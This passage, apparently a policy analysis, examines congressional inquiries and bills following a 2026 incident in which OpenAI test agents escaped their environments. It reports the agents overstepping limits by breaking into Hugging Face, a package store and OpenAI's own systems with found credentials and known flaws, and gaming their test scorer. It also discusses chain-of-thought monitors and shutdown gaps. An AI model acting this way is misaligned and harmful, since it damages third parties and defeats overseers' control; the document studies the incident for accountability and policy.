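Before OpenAI's admission, Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, had proposed that companies submit their most powerful models to the NSA for testing before releasing them to the public. Warner spoke to OpenAI employees after the news came out and said the incident was "precisely why" such testing was necessary.

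It is a weaker example than he suggested, because most of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. A rule about testing before release would not have covered that model. *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman After New Reporting* (2026), from Senator Blumenthal's office, promotes the Hawley and Blumenthal bill as a response to such failures, but the bill likewise requires developers to submit information before they deploy a system. Such laws would also need to cover models that companies keep for themselves in order to reach the sort of model that did most of the damage in July.

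Sanders proposed a far more sweeping bill in the week of Hawley's letter. It would ban the development and deployment of "superintelligent AI", which usually means AI that far exceeds human abilities. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a federal regulator had set safety rules. Casar agreed to sponsor the House version. If such a pause had been in force in June, it could have stopped OpenAI from training the research model. But it would also halt a great deal of harmless work, and Congress would have to define "advanced" and "superintelligent" clearly enough for a company to know when it had to stop.

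The proposals also differ on which part of the government should be in charge. Lieu and Moran chose Homeland Security, Warner chose the NSA, and Hawley and Blumenthal would give the job to the Department of Energy. The audit bill would give it to Commerce. Sanders wants to wait for a regulator's rules. Five Democratic senators asked the administration which agency was responsible.

None of these proposals was law when Hawley wrote. Lieu and Moran's bill and the audit bill had been public since July. Sanders had announced his bill but had not introduced it as of 10 September. Earlier efforts have made little progress. In 2024, a bipartisan Senate working group recommended that the country spend at least $32 billion on AI over three years, including on safeguards, but the Associated Press reports that Congress has done little about it. A bill on children's safety online, a much more familiar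 subject, has stalled repeatedly despite support from both parties.

The sponsors also have little time, because this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed both chambers by then will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

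## OpenAI's answers and how to judge them

OpenAI's first response to Hawley was a short statement to reporters on 10 September. "We conducted an extensive investigation and published a detailed report", its spokesman Nate Evans said in the Associated Press story on ABC News, referring to the August report. The brevity is forgivable, since no company could answer sixteen questions on the day a letter becomes public, but Hawley had already complained about that report.

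### What is known since the deadline

A search of the news on 6 December 2026 found no published reply to Hawley's questions. It also found no documents, briefing, subpoena or findings from his investigation, and no coverage of the investigation after 11 September. Hawley spoke at a Senate hearing on AI agents on 30 September, the day before his deadline.

OpenAI may still have answered Hawley in full, or it may have asked for more time. Committees often keep what they receive private while they work on it, and companies often send documents in batches, long after the date in the letter. If OpenAI had refused outright, Hawley would have had good reason to complain publicly, so the lack of any reported complaint is slight evidence against a refusal. It would also fit a stalled investigation.

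Senators may also have learned about the breach at a private Senate briefing. The Next Web reported that Bernie Sanders had arranged it for 16 September and that a researcher who had investigated the breach was due to speak. If the researcher was one of the outside reviewers, senators could have heard a good account of the agents' conduct, but probably little about OpenAI's managers, whom the review did not cover.

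### How OpenAI answered Casar

OpenAI's reply to Greg Casar, who had sent it 23 questions about the same breach, is the best public evidence of how the company answers Congress. Casar dates the reply 31 August, but The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) dates it 2 September, the day Casar's office responded.

Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026) describes a reply that was largely about improvements, although most of Casar's questions were about what had already happened. OpenAI told Casar and Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, that its engineers were developing a way to shut AI systems down automatically. The company would also monitor more closely which tools its agents used and what steps they took, and it had made the internet harder to reach during safety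 tests. OpenAI had already described the shutdown work publicly on 26 August as an "end goal", without giving a date for it.

On questions about past events, OpenAI mostly referred Casar to documents that were already public, including technical reports by Hugging Face and by JFrog, which makes the package store's software. That is fair if the documents contain the answers, and some did. Casar asked whether OpenAI discovered the breach before or after Hugging Face did, and the August report makes clear that it was after. He also asked whether monitoring covered the tests, and it did not. But a reader who has to match 23 questions against half a dozen documents can easily miss the questions that no document answers, and neither Hugging Face nor JFrog can explain decisions made inside OpenAI.

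In his letter of 2 September, Casar called the reply "insufficient" and listed its gaps. The table pairs three questions from the August letter, published by Rep. Greg Casar's office (2026), with the answers as he described them.

| What Casar asked | What OpenAI answered | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| How many times had these models, or others in the same family, got onto the internet without permission during training or testing? | A footnote acknowledging "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" | A count, and any description of the incidents |
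| What danger level had OpenAI given the models under its Preparedness Framework, who decided and when, and were the required safeguards in place? | No answer | All of it |
| What exactly were the agents' instructions and scoring incentives? | Descriptions in the August report and the outside review | The instructions themselves |

The count should have been the easiest answer for OpenAI to supply. The company later told California that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing. That isn't quite the same measure, but it shows that OpenAI could produce a number when it had to.

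The danger level is harder to judge from outside. OpenAI never meant to release the main model, and nobody may have graded it. If so, saying that would have been a complete answer, though an embarrassing one.

The exact instructions matter because telling an agent to stay inside its test environment takes almost no effort. In the August report, OpenAI compares its coding product's instructions, which encourage a model to stay within bounds, with the "lightweight, generic" ones it uses to test research models. In early experiments, OpenAI found that agents given the product's instructions and software attacked outside systems far less often. Casar could reasonably want to read what, if anything, the July agents had been told about limits.

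Reuters had reported that monitoring systems were disconnected during earlier tests, and Representative Casar asked OpenAI to describe each case. OpenAI could easily have denied the report if it was false, but in September Casar wrote that no OpenAI document had described, confirmed or denied the cases.

His complaint about the data and credentials the agents took was less fair, because the August report partly explains what happened to them. OpenAI preserved and then removed the files that agents had stored on an outside service, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found there.

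### What a full answer would contain

Hawley's letter and Casar's had different aims, but the same standard would do for a reply to either. A full answer would

- respond to every question, even if only to decline it
- identify who made each decision, at least by job title, and when
- supply the original records as well as any summary
- give a reason for each redaction
- contain enough for someone outside OpenAI to check it.

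A good answer to the question of who authorised the restart of the hacking tests on 7 July might give the approver's job title and the time of approval. OpenAI would attach the approval and the incident ticket the approver had read, with two lines blacked out and a note explaining that they describe a flaw JFrog has not yet fixed. If nobody had approved the restart, OpenAI would say so and attach the log of the tests starting again. Hawley's staff could compare the times with other records and ask to interview the approver. The answer would fit on a few pages, much less than OpenAI has already published.

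A very long reply could also be inadequate. Hawley asked for a great deal of technical material, and OpenAI could send so much that he would struggle to find the answers in it.

### How the August report measures up

Evans presented OpenAI's August report as the response to Hawley, so it is fair to ask how much of what he asked it answers. But OpenAI published the report two weeks before Hawley wrote, so it would be unreasonable to fault the company for not following his questions.

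OpenAI's technical report gives a very good account of what the agents did. It times key events to the minute, beginning on 20 April, when agents first wrote a file to the package store. It describes one agent trying and failing to reach the internet through the store on 8 May, and another using a stranger's exposed Hugging Face login on 13 May to look for a file. The timeline in OpenAI's blog post of the same day starts on 12 May and leaves out all three events, so the technical report is the better source for when the trouble began.

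OpenAI is much vaguer about people. It refers to "an internal team", "on-call response staff" and unnamed leaders, and its sentence about the restart mentions no one: "Cyber evaluation workloads resumed on July 7." OpenAI can reasonably leave out the names of junior staff, because publishing them would probably bring those people a lot of abuse and tell the public very little, but it is harder to justify leaving out the job title of whoever approved the restart.

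OpenAI may still be reviewing how it responds when models misbehave in training and testing. It wrote in August that it was "separately continuing to review" this, which was a decent reason to say little then. It promised that the review would lead to improvements but did not promise to publish its findings, so Hawley could ask for them specifically.

The report contains few original records. OpenAI chose which extracts from the agents' messages and reasoning to publish, and most of them are in the blog post. Its graph shows agents probing their surroundings more and more often, but it covers only "some part" of one training run, so a reader can't tell what happened in the rest. The report includes no messages, tickets or approvals written by employees.

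OpenAI blacked out parts of the report and does not explain why in the body. It also names JFrog and Modal but calls one affected company "Organization 1" without giving a reason. That company may well have asked to stay anonymous, but OpenAI could have said so in one sentence.

Outsiders can check some of the report against Hugging Face's own records of the attack, which OpenAI does not control. When the two companies compared records on 20 July, Hugging Face's contained the network address of OpenAI's package store and the same Organization 1 account that OpenAI had found. This strongly confirms who the intruder was. But no other company has equivalent records of what happened inside OpenAI.

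OpenAI relied partly on CrowdStrike, a large security company, to confirm its main findings about events inside its network. OpenAI hired CrowdStrike to assist its lawyers. Companies often do this so they can later claim that the findings are legally privileged, meaning that an opponent in court can't demand them. But in 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on its data breach, even though the firm had worked under the bank's lawyers. Congressional committees also maintain that they can decide whether to respect the privilege, though in practice they usually negotiate over it.

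OpenAI's explanations of the agents' motives show the value of an outside check. Casar had asked what the agents were after, and OpenAI gave him two rather different answers, published on the same day. In its technical report, OpenAI still explains the attack mainly as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the test. In its blog post, it accepts the better explanation, from the outside reviewers it had let in, that the agents were mostly trying to fool the scorer.

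OpenAI's reply to Casar is worse by the same standard. Casar says OpenAI skipped several questions without saying it was declining to answer them, sent no logs, and left him to check its claims against its own publications. OpenAI can't be blamed for not saying who approved the July restart, because Casar didn't ask about that in any of his 23 questions.

### Reasons for holding things back

Some of what Hawley and Casar want would be dangerous to publish. The agents found new flaws in JFrog's software, which other companies also use, and OpenAI worked with JFrog to reproduce them and test the fixes. Customers who haven't installed the fixes are still exposed, which is a good reason to black out working instructions for an attack. But OpenAI described several of the flaws in some detail in the August report, so it should be able to explain why the parts it removed are more sensitive.

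OpenAI also has no right to publish Hugging Face's private code, which the logs probably contain.

Trade secrets are also a reasonable concern. OpenAI trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and the details would help competitors and anyone trying to build a better hacking tool. Competitors could also use long transcripts of the model's reasoning to train their own models. But these concerns don't apply to an email about whether to restart a test.

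The threat of lawsuits is probably the main reason for OpenAI's caution. Alabama and California are pursuing the company, so anything it writes to a senator could turn up in court, and most lawyers would tell it to write as little as possible. That advice is sensible for OpenAI, but it is a much stronger reason to avoid writing new explanations than to withhold records from July, which already exist and which California's lawyers can demand anyway.

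OpenAI and the subcommittee could avoid most of these problems by using common legal methods. OpenAI could let Hawley's staff read sensitive documents in a supervised room without taking copies. For anything it refused to show them, it could list each document's date, author, recipients and the reason for withholding it. If the list included a message from the last week of May about agents on the internet, the subcommittee would know that somebody had reported the problem, and to whom, without reading the message.

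### The attack on OpenAI's own computers

OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing what the agents did inside its own network, because outsiders would have struggled to find out. The August report has the details.

On 9 July, two days before agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, an agent tampered with the package store's copy of a trusted piece of software. The agent was trying to take over the computer it was supposed to attack in its own test, but the next test to request that software could have received the altered version and run it automatically. OpenAI found no evidence that any test had run it.

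Ten days later, agents in two separate tests broke further into OpenAI's systems. One group used a publicly known flaw to take over the machine it was running on, then spread to other machines. The second group, which ran on a different research model, found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package store and used them to gain administrator access again. Agents also set up connections that may have exposed a small part of OpenAI's internal systems to the internet.

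This second model came from the same family as Astra. OpenAI points out that the two had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour. That difference matters, and it would be wrong to say that Astra attacked OpenAI. But Casar had asked in August whether OpenAI's forthcoming models were related to the ones in the breach, and OpenAI comes closest to answering him in this passage. The shared family also makes the questions Blumenthal and Van Hollen asked about Astra in September more relevant.

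OpenAI says the activity in its own network was not part of the chain of events that led to the Hugging Face breach. This seems right, but the two were still connected, because the agents on 19 July used material left over from the earlier attack, which nobody at OpenAI had yet noticed or cleaned up.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI described its training pause more narrowly as it gave more detail. Casar's letter quotes Altman saying on a podcast published on 28 July that the company had "paused training". In August, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that the pause had covered some aspects of training. On 26 August, OpenAI specified that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold, while some other research was slowly resuming. These statements don't contradict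 one another, but someone who had heard only the podcast might have imagined a much broader pause. The pause did not rule out releases, and Astra came out eight days after the August report.

OpenAI's shutdown of the research model shows how hard it is, even for the company itself, to be sure that a model is no longer in use. By 23 July its staff had reported that everything running on that family of models was off, but on 29 July they found another version still in use and shut it down. OpenAI's assurance that something has stopped could therefore be wrong even if given in good faith.

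The promised monitoring would fix the most obvious failure in July. OpenAI now requires automated monitors to read the chain of thought in all reinforcement learning and testing where a model uses tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For models like Astra, the rule covers any use with tools. But in the technical report, OpenAI describes covering all such work as a "goal", so the rule may have taken effect before the monitors were in place everywhere. The monitors also depend on models writing their reasoning openly, as the July agents did, and Astra's reasoning reveals less.

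Much of the rest of the plan was unfinished in August. OpenAI labelled its list of security work "Changes made", but it was still developing or expanding many of the items, including the tool for stopping every test of a given kind at once. Hawley could usefully ask which changes were complete on 1 October.

The design of the new test environments addresses what went wrong. High-risk programs now have to run behind two separate layers of network controls, so breaking through one should no longer be enough to reach the internet. OpenAI is also rewarding models in training for recognising that a task is broken and stopping or asking for help. This is sensible because many of the July agents were stuck on tasks no model had ever solved, but nobody will know how well the training works until a persistent agent meets another impossible task.

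For Hawley, OpenAI's most interesting promise is a small procedural one, to make clearer who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Companies don't usually clarify rules that are already clear, so the promise suggests that in July it was uncertain who had to approve a restart, or whether anyone did. That would be consistent with the tests having restarted without anyone deciding that they should.

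OpenAI says its safety governance bodies, including an internal group of safety leaders and the Safety and Security Committee, reviewed both the investigation and the repairs. This partly answers Blumenthal's question about the committee's role. In August, OpenAI did not say when the committee first heard about the breach or whether the company had declined any of the committee's requests.

### OpenAI's request for mandatory rules

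On 9 September, the date on Hawley's letter, OpenAI asked Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules for AI. The Next Web reports that the rules would require written notice whenever a model gets round security controls. Researchers then said that OpenAI's agents had used at least ten more websites that the company had not disclosed.

The proposal could be a good one, even though OpenAI may have made it to look responsible at an awkward moment and to help write the rules rather than have them imposed. A duty to give notice would have applied by 5 July at the latest, when staff found that agents had taken over the package store. Someone outside the company might then have asked whether it was wise to restart the tests two days later.

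Its usefulness depends on what counts as bypassing a security control. The agents on the German wiki already had permission to use the web, so a company could argue that they had bypassed nothing and that it had nothing to report. Casar's list of specific behaviours would be a better starting point for a legal definition. OpenAI also doesn't need a law to give notice, and it could have told the public about the wiki when its staff found out.

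### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October, eight days after Hawley's deadline, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the three had been involved in the investigation of the breach.

OpenAI accused the three safety researchers it fired of a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave no further details of what the researchers had done.

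The three researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, one of the two groups behind the outside review. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody had explained what he did wrong. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable. The researchers said in their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies that he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

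We can't tell from this who is right. The two accounts also conflict less than they seem to, because a researcher could break a company rule by sharing something useful with an outside reviewer. Whether that happened depends on what the researchers shared and what the rule was. OpenAI has good reason not to publish sensitive information to prove that someone leaked it, but it could have published the rule. Until it does, other employees who deal with outside reviewers have to guess how much they can safely say.

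The researchers worry most about the effect on other staff. They wrote that the way OpenAI had talked about their dismissals, inside and outside the company, had discouraged open disagreement about safety. They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company. Even if OpenAI was entirely justified, other staff could be about as reluctant to speak up, and future outside reviews will depend on their willingness to talk.

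At the end of October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that they also wanted the company to continue its model pause until there was independent oversight.

The dismissals may have given Hawley three witnesses. Korbak in particular might be able to tell him what METR asked for and did not get, which Hawley complained about in his letter. None of the three is known to have been involved in the July restart. They may still owe OpenAI confidentiality, so a subpoena would make it easier for them to talk. Hawley could begin by inviting them to a voluntary interview.

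## Doubts about the investigation and Hawley's record

Hawley had already invited Altman to testify on 30 September, the day before the documents were due, at a hearing of his own subcommittee on attacks by AI agents. Altman declined. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), OpenAI said the invitation had arrived only on the Friday before, and that it had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks. Five days is short notice for a chief executive whose lawyers would want to check his testimony. But Altman had had Hawley's sixteen questions for three weeks by then, so the subject can't have surprised him.

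Five witnesses testified under oath without him. They were Chris Painter, the president of METR, which supplied two of the three outside reviewers; Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, another group that tests AI models; Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University; Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, which protects industrial equipment from hackers; and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about AI. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Painter asked for more public disclosure of what the most advanced models can do and of incidents involving them.

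The five panelists were well placed to advise on legislation, but none was in a position to know who approved the July restart. Hawley had also announced a liability bill the day before the hearing. He had therefore chosen his remedy before OpenAI's answers were due, and a sceptic could reasonably ask how much he needed them.

### Is the investigation publicity?

Hawley has political reasons to take on an AI company. Axios' *Inside Josh Hawley's anti-AI strategy* describes him as a possible 2028 presidential candidate who is betting that worries about children, jobs and electricity bills will turn Republicans against big technology companies. Politico reported on 2 October that his position had exposed a split in the party. In that article, which Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026) summarises, the Republican strategist Jason Roe predicted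 that politicians who took up the issue would probably win support outside their own party.

The timing of the letter adds to the suspicion. OpenAI admitted its part in the breach on 21 July, and Ogles and Ramirez wrote to Altman ten days later. Hawley held a hearing on AI on 4 August, but it was about companies using AI and personal data to set prices (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley Exposes Predatory AI Surveillance Pricing, Consumer Data Harvesting in Subcommittee Hearing*, 2026). He did not write to Altman until the week in September when Jacob Coxon's resignation had put human extinction in the news, and his letter mentioned extinction.

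AI agents escaping from tests had not been Hawley's main concern before the investigation. He didn't mention them in June in *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It* (Hawley, 2026), where he named jobs, data centres and safety as the AI questions of the day. His section on safety was about chatbots and children, and he called "your child's bedroom" the most dangerous frontier of AI.

In Hawley's defense, the August report gave him a good reason to write when he did, since it was OpenAI's first full account of what its staff had seen in May. His interest in the company also long predates the breach. *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023), published by his office, records that he questioned Altman in May 2023, at a hearing where he was already raising company liability. In September 2025, ten months before the breach became public, he introduced a bill covering loss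 of control of AI systems. He seems to have had a real but secondary interest in runaway AI, and to have given it much more attention after the issue drew wider attention.

It is also unclear whether the investigation helps Hawley politically. On 14 September President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX", and a Republican who wants the party's nomination takes a risk by contradicting him. That risk may be smaller than it looks, since more than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the broadcaster MS NOW that they took the dangers of AI seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026).

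Politico also thought that Hawley was repairing alliances with Democrats, which had suffered after he voted against certifying the 2020 election. He had already written AI bills with Richard Blumenthal and Dick Durbin, and letters about AI scams with Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire in December 2025. Working with Democrats is useful for passing laws, but it won't win many votes in a Republican primary.

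Hawley's motives have no bearing on whether his questions are good. We don't know who let the hacking tests resume on 7 July, and it is important to find out, whether he asks because he fears AI or because he wants to be president. Ambition might even make him more persistent, because an embarrassing message from inside OpenAI would get far more coverage than his letter did.

His motives matter more for what he does with the answers. If OpenAI sent him proof that its security staff had tried hard to break out of the rebuilt package store before the restart, it would be awkward for him, because he has already called the company reckless. He might withhold it if he cared more about headlines than facts. Senate rules give some protection against this, because every member of a committee has access to its records, so Andy Kim or Blumenthal could object if Hawley published only the damaging parts.

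### What his earlier inquiries produced

Hawley's 2025 investigation of AI chatbots is the best guide to what he does after sending a letter. He opened it through a Judiciary subcommittee he chairs, the day after reporters obtained internal Meta rules that allowed the company's chatbots to have "romantic" and "sensual" exchanges with children.

*'Kids Deserve Protection'* (2025), from Senator Hawley's office, contains the full demand. He asked Meta for every draft and final version of the rules, the manuals for enforcing them, safety reviews and incident reports concerning children, and drafts of what it told the public and regulators. He also asked for documents that would show how Meta came to remove or revise the rules: "who decided, when, why, who was notified".

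He then widened the inquiry to five companies, including OpenAI. The table sets both stages beside the current investigation.

| Inquiry | What Hawley demanded | Due | What followed publicly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's chatbots, 15 August 2025 | The internal rules, their history and related safety records | 19 September 2025 | A hearing on 16 September with parents and experts, then requests to more companies |
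| Chatbots at Character.AI, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Snap, 18 September 2025 | Documents and communications about chatbot policies | 17 October 2025 | A bill on chatbots and children, which the Judiciary Committee passed 22–0 in April 2026 |
| The breach, 9 September 2026 | Answers to sixteen questions, and documents | 1 October 2026 | A liability bill announced on 29 September and a hearing the next day |

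In 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, turned down an invitation to testify, much as Altman did a year later. The hearing went ahead with parents who blamed chatbots for harming their children. *Chairman Hawley Exposes AI Chatbots for Harming Children* (2025), from Hawley's office, reports that one mother testified under a false name about an app that the Apple store had advertised as "fun and safe" for children aged twelve and over.

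It is harder to tell what the companies handed over. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Probed Over Risks to Teen Safety After Senate Testimony* (2025) reported on the day of the request that OpenAI had not immediately responded to questions from the press, but this does not show what it later sent. Hawley's office announced at the time that he had offered the companies confidentiality agreements, so they could have given him a great deal without the public knowing.

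In a newspaper article in June 2026, eight months after the second deadline, Hawley cited nothing that a company had given his subcommittee. He relied on the leaked Meta rules to show how the companies behaved in private, and on parents' testimony to show the harm. He may have left out the companies' documents because they were confidential or because compliance manuals don't suit a newspaper article, but the omission is slight evidence that his case did not depend on them.

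It is therefore unfair to call Hawley's inquiries mere publicity. The chatbot bill cleared committee with no opposing votes eight months after the first letter, which is fast for the Senate. The inquiry worked as a campaign for a law, but we don't know whether it uncovered anything new. That hardly mattered for chatbots, because the parents had seen the conversations and the rules had already leaked. In the case of the breach, however, nobody outside OpenAI saw the decision to restart the tests, so a hearing with outside experts cannot make up for missing records. If Hawley takes the same approach again, he could end up with a good liability law and still not know whether OpenAI was reckless.

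Hawley's letter to Meta does show that he knows how to demand documents showing who made a decision, when and why. If he made the same demand about OpenAI's restart, the company would find it difficult to answer with a policy manual.

### Hawley's AI bills

Hawley's most relevant bill is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which he and Blumenthal introduced on 29 September 2025. Developers of the most advanced AI systems would have to submit them to the Department of Energy for testing before release. MacKenzie, in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, explains that the department would check in particular whether someone could turn a system into a weapon and whether its developer could lose control of it. The bill sets a fine of at least $1 million a day for companies that refuse. The department would also use the results to recommend how the government should oversee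 AI in the long run, including any "superintelligence".

The choice of the Energy Department makes some sense because it runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, so it has scientists who are used to testing dangerous things in secret. Hawley argued for the bill by saying that Congress and the public needed to be "better informed about potential risks", according to the announcement that Capitol Releases reproduced.

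The bill is weaker where it goes beyond safety. Roll Call notes that the "adverse AI incidents" it covers include damage to civil liberties, economic competition and "healthy labor markets". A laboratory can test whether a model is able to break into a power company, but it's hard to imagine a test of whether it will harm the labour market. Including such harms makes the bill easy for opponents to criticise.

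Because the Act concerns testing before release, it would have covered GPT-5.6 Sol but not the research model behind most of the attack. Testing Sol would have helped only if the department had run it with its filters off and for days at a time, as OpenAI did.

The Act has made little progress. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a page that tracks the bill, lists two cosponsors, one from each party. Only one of them sits on the 28-member Commerce Committee, to which the Senate sent the bill, and Hawley is not a member. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz of Texas, thinks the industry's warnings are self-serving and has pushed to stop states from regulating AI, a push Hawley opposed.

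Hawley and Blumenthal tried to get round this in September by asking the leaders of Congress for a vote. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote in a letter published by Axios. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes the letter. They had some hope in the Senate, where *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) quotes the Republican leader, John Thune, as saying of rules for the most advanced models that "guardrails there make sense to me". But Thune wanted a "light touch", and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Speaker Johnson also signalled that the House would do nothing about AI before a recess lasting until after the November election. At the hearing on 30 September, a year and a day after introducing the bill, Blumenthal was still asking colleagues to support it.

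Hawley has made many other proposals on AI, many of them with Democrats. Most do not concern agents breaking out of test environments.

| Bill | What it would do | Would it have applied to the breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Evaluation Act, with Blumenthal | Require federal testing before release | To GPT-5.6 Sol, but not to the main research model |
| AI LEAD Act, with Durbin | Treat AI systems as products, so that people can sue over harm | Doubtful for a model that OpenAI never sold |
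| Liability bill announced in September 2026 | Make companies liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment | Yes, if someone could prove recklessness |
| GUARD Act | Restrict chatbots for children and punish companies whose chatbots solicit them or encourage self-harm | No |
| AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, with Blumenthal | Let people sue over the use of their creative work and personal data | No |
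| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Make companies disclose layoffs caused by AI | No |

Hawley's most popular bill, the GUARD Act, did pass the Judiciary Committee, on which he sits. But it then stalled, and in June he complained that pressure from technology companies was keeping it from a vote of the full Senate.

Hawley asked Altman who is liable when AI "goes rogue", and the AI LEAD Act already contained much of the answer. *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Hawley's office, explains that classing AI systems as products would let people bring claims over them as they can over a faulty car. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, noted that the bill defines harm broadly. The definition includes emotional distress and even "distortion of a person's behavior" that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. That is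 a fair worry for a company that makes chatbots, but it matters much less for the breach, where the harm was an intrusion into somebody's servers.

Hugging Face would have difficulty making a product liability claim, because product liability has traditionally applied to things that a company sells or distributes, and OpenAI did neither with its research model. Hawley said at the hearing that AI agents are "a product" and that those who make them recklessly should pay. To cover the July agents, he would need to define "product" to include a model still in the laboratory.

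Accounts differ on the standard of fault Hawley wants. Krishnan writes that Hawley was pushing for strict liability, under which a company pays for the damage however careful it was. Roll Call describes his new bill as being about reckless design, which is close to the opposite. Hugging Face would need to show only that OpenAI's agents did the damage under strict liability, which OpenAI admits, but a recklessness standard would also require proof that OpenAI was reckless, which Hawley himself cannot yet provide.

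It can already sue for negligence, which is easier to prove, though courts often refuse to award damages for purely financial losses in negligence cases. A federal law could allow those damages, but if it made companies liable only for recklessness and overrode state law, victims could be worse off than they are now.

Hawley also wants to clarify that the criminal penalties for hacking apply to companies and users who deploy an agent to commit crimes. That may be worth clarifying, but it would not cover the July attack either, because that attack was apparently unintended.

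### Could the government use the laws it has?

Whitney Curry Wimbish and David Dayen of *The American Prospect*, a left-wing magazine, think the whole debate has become hysterical. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026), they call mass panic the worst setting for making sound policy and ask why Congress doesn't "just use existing laws". They also suspect that the sudden talk of slowing down may be about money, because OpenAI and Anthropic are spending investors' funds quickly. The biggest companies want permission to coordinate, which would normally raise suspicions of a cartel.

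They mainly criticize Democrats and the companies, and they were writing more about the panic over extinction than about Hawley's questions. Still, if existing law is good enough, his bills are unnecessary and the investigation loses part of its purpose.

Ohm gave the subcommittee a more detailed version of the argument. He pointed out that the Federal Trade Commission can already act against unfair and deceptive business practices, and that state courts have centuries of experience applying old liability principles to new machines. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, for example, relies on existing laws.

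But Ohm did not think existing law was enough. He warned that hacking laws often require proof of intent, a standard legislators wrote with human criminals in mind, and he encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. Existing laws also mostly apply after something has gone wrong and somebody has found out. California could sue because Hugging Face and OpenAI had disclosed the breach. No American law obliged OpenAI to disclose what its agents had done on the German wiki.

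This is also a weak argument against an investigation, because Congress needs to know what happened inside OpenAI before it can sensibly decide whether existing laws would have prevented the breach or can deal with it.

Jessica Melugin of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, told a radio programme that Hawley's concerns about AI were legitimate but his remedies relied too much on government. *Senator Hawley’s AI Concerns Are Legitimate But His Government-First Conclusions Are Wrong*, from Chicago's Morning Answer, reports her view that AI companies already have better incentives to behave responsibly than he suggests. She said their executives would not escape the effects if civilisation collapsed.

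That argument is reasonable for the end of the world but weak for smaller disasters. OpenAI's executives could be unharmed if another company's servers were wrecked. Hugging Face had to clean up after a test that it had not agreed to and that could only have benefited OpenAI. Unless OpenAI has to pay for such damage, it has too little reason to spend money on preventing it. Economists who generally dislike regulation often favour liability for this reason.

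### Republicans who think the warnings are self-serving

Several Republican senators took the warnings from AI researchers in September as a sales pitch. Cruz told Raw Story (*'I'm not buying it'*, 2026) that the warnings looked like "rent-seeking", which means using government to gain profits that a company could not win by competing. He thought the big AI companies wanted rules that would protect their dominance by keeping out new rivals. Rick Scott of Florida said that when he was governor, companies asked him for regulation all the time because they wanted no competition. Ted Budd of North Carolina wondered whether the companies were creating demand for security products that they would later sell.

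These suspicions have some basis. OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory safety rules on the same day as Hawley's letter, and a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford compliance staff that a startup can't. Any senator who drafts a bill with OpenAI's help should consider that advantage.

They are a much better objection to OpenAI's proposals than to Hawley's investigation. The breach actually happened, and OpenAI handled it like a company with something to lose. Hugging Face disclosed it first. OpenAI kept quiet about the German wiki until reporters found out. Two days after Hawley's letter, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's agents had also attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software to programmers, two months before they attacked Hugging Face. A company trying to frighten Congress into protecting it would hardly have left others to reveal these incidents.

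Hawley put the extinction estimate in his letter, which gives any colleague who thinks such estimates are marketing a reason to dismiss the whole letter.

Scott also sits on Hawley's subcommittee, and at the hearing he and Joni Ernst of Iowa were more concerned about falling behind China. That is a reasonable argument against some of the heavier proposals, such as a long pause in development, but a very weak one against an inquiry into one company's tests. Finding an approval record and a few weeks of messages would take lawyers' time and hardly any of the researchers'. The breach slowed OpenAI far more, because the company paused some of its training to deal with it.

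Ashley Moody of Florida was the closest to Hawley's position among the other Republicans who spoke. She asked the witnesses about transparency and about laws on sharing information and reporting incidents. Kim, the senior Democrat, said the country could not rely on voluntary commitments from the companies. Hawley may therefore find it easier to get a subpoena with Kim's consent than with votes from his own party.

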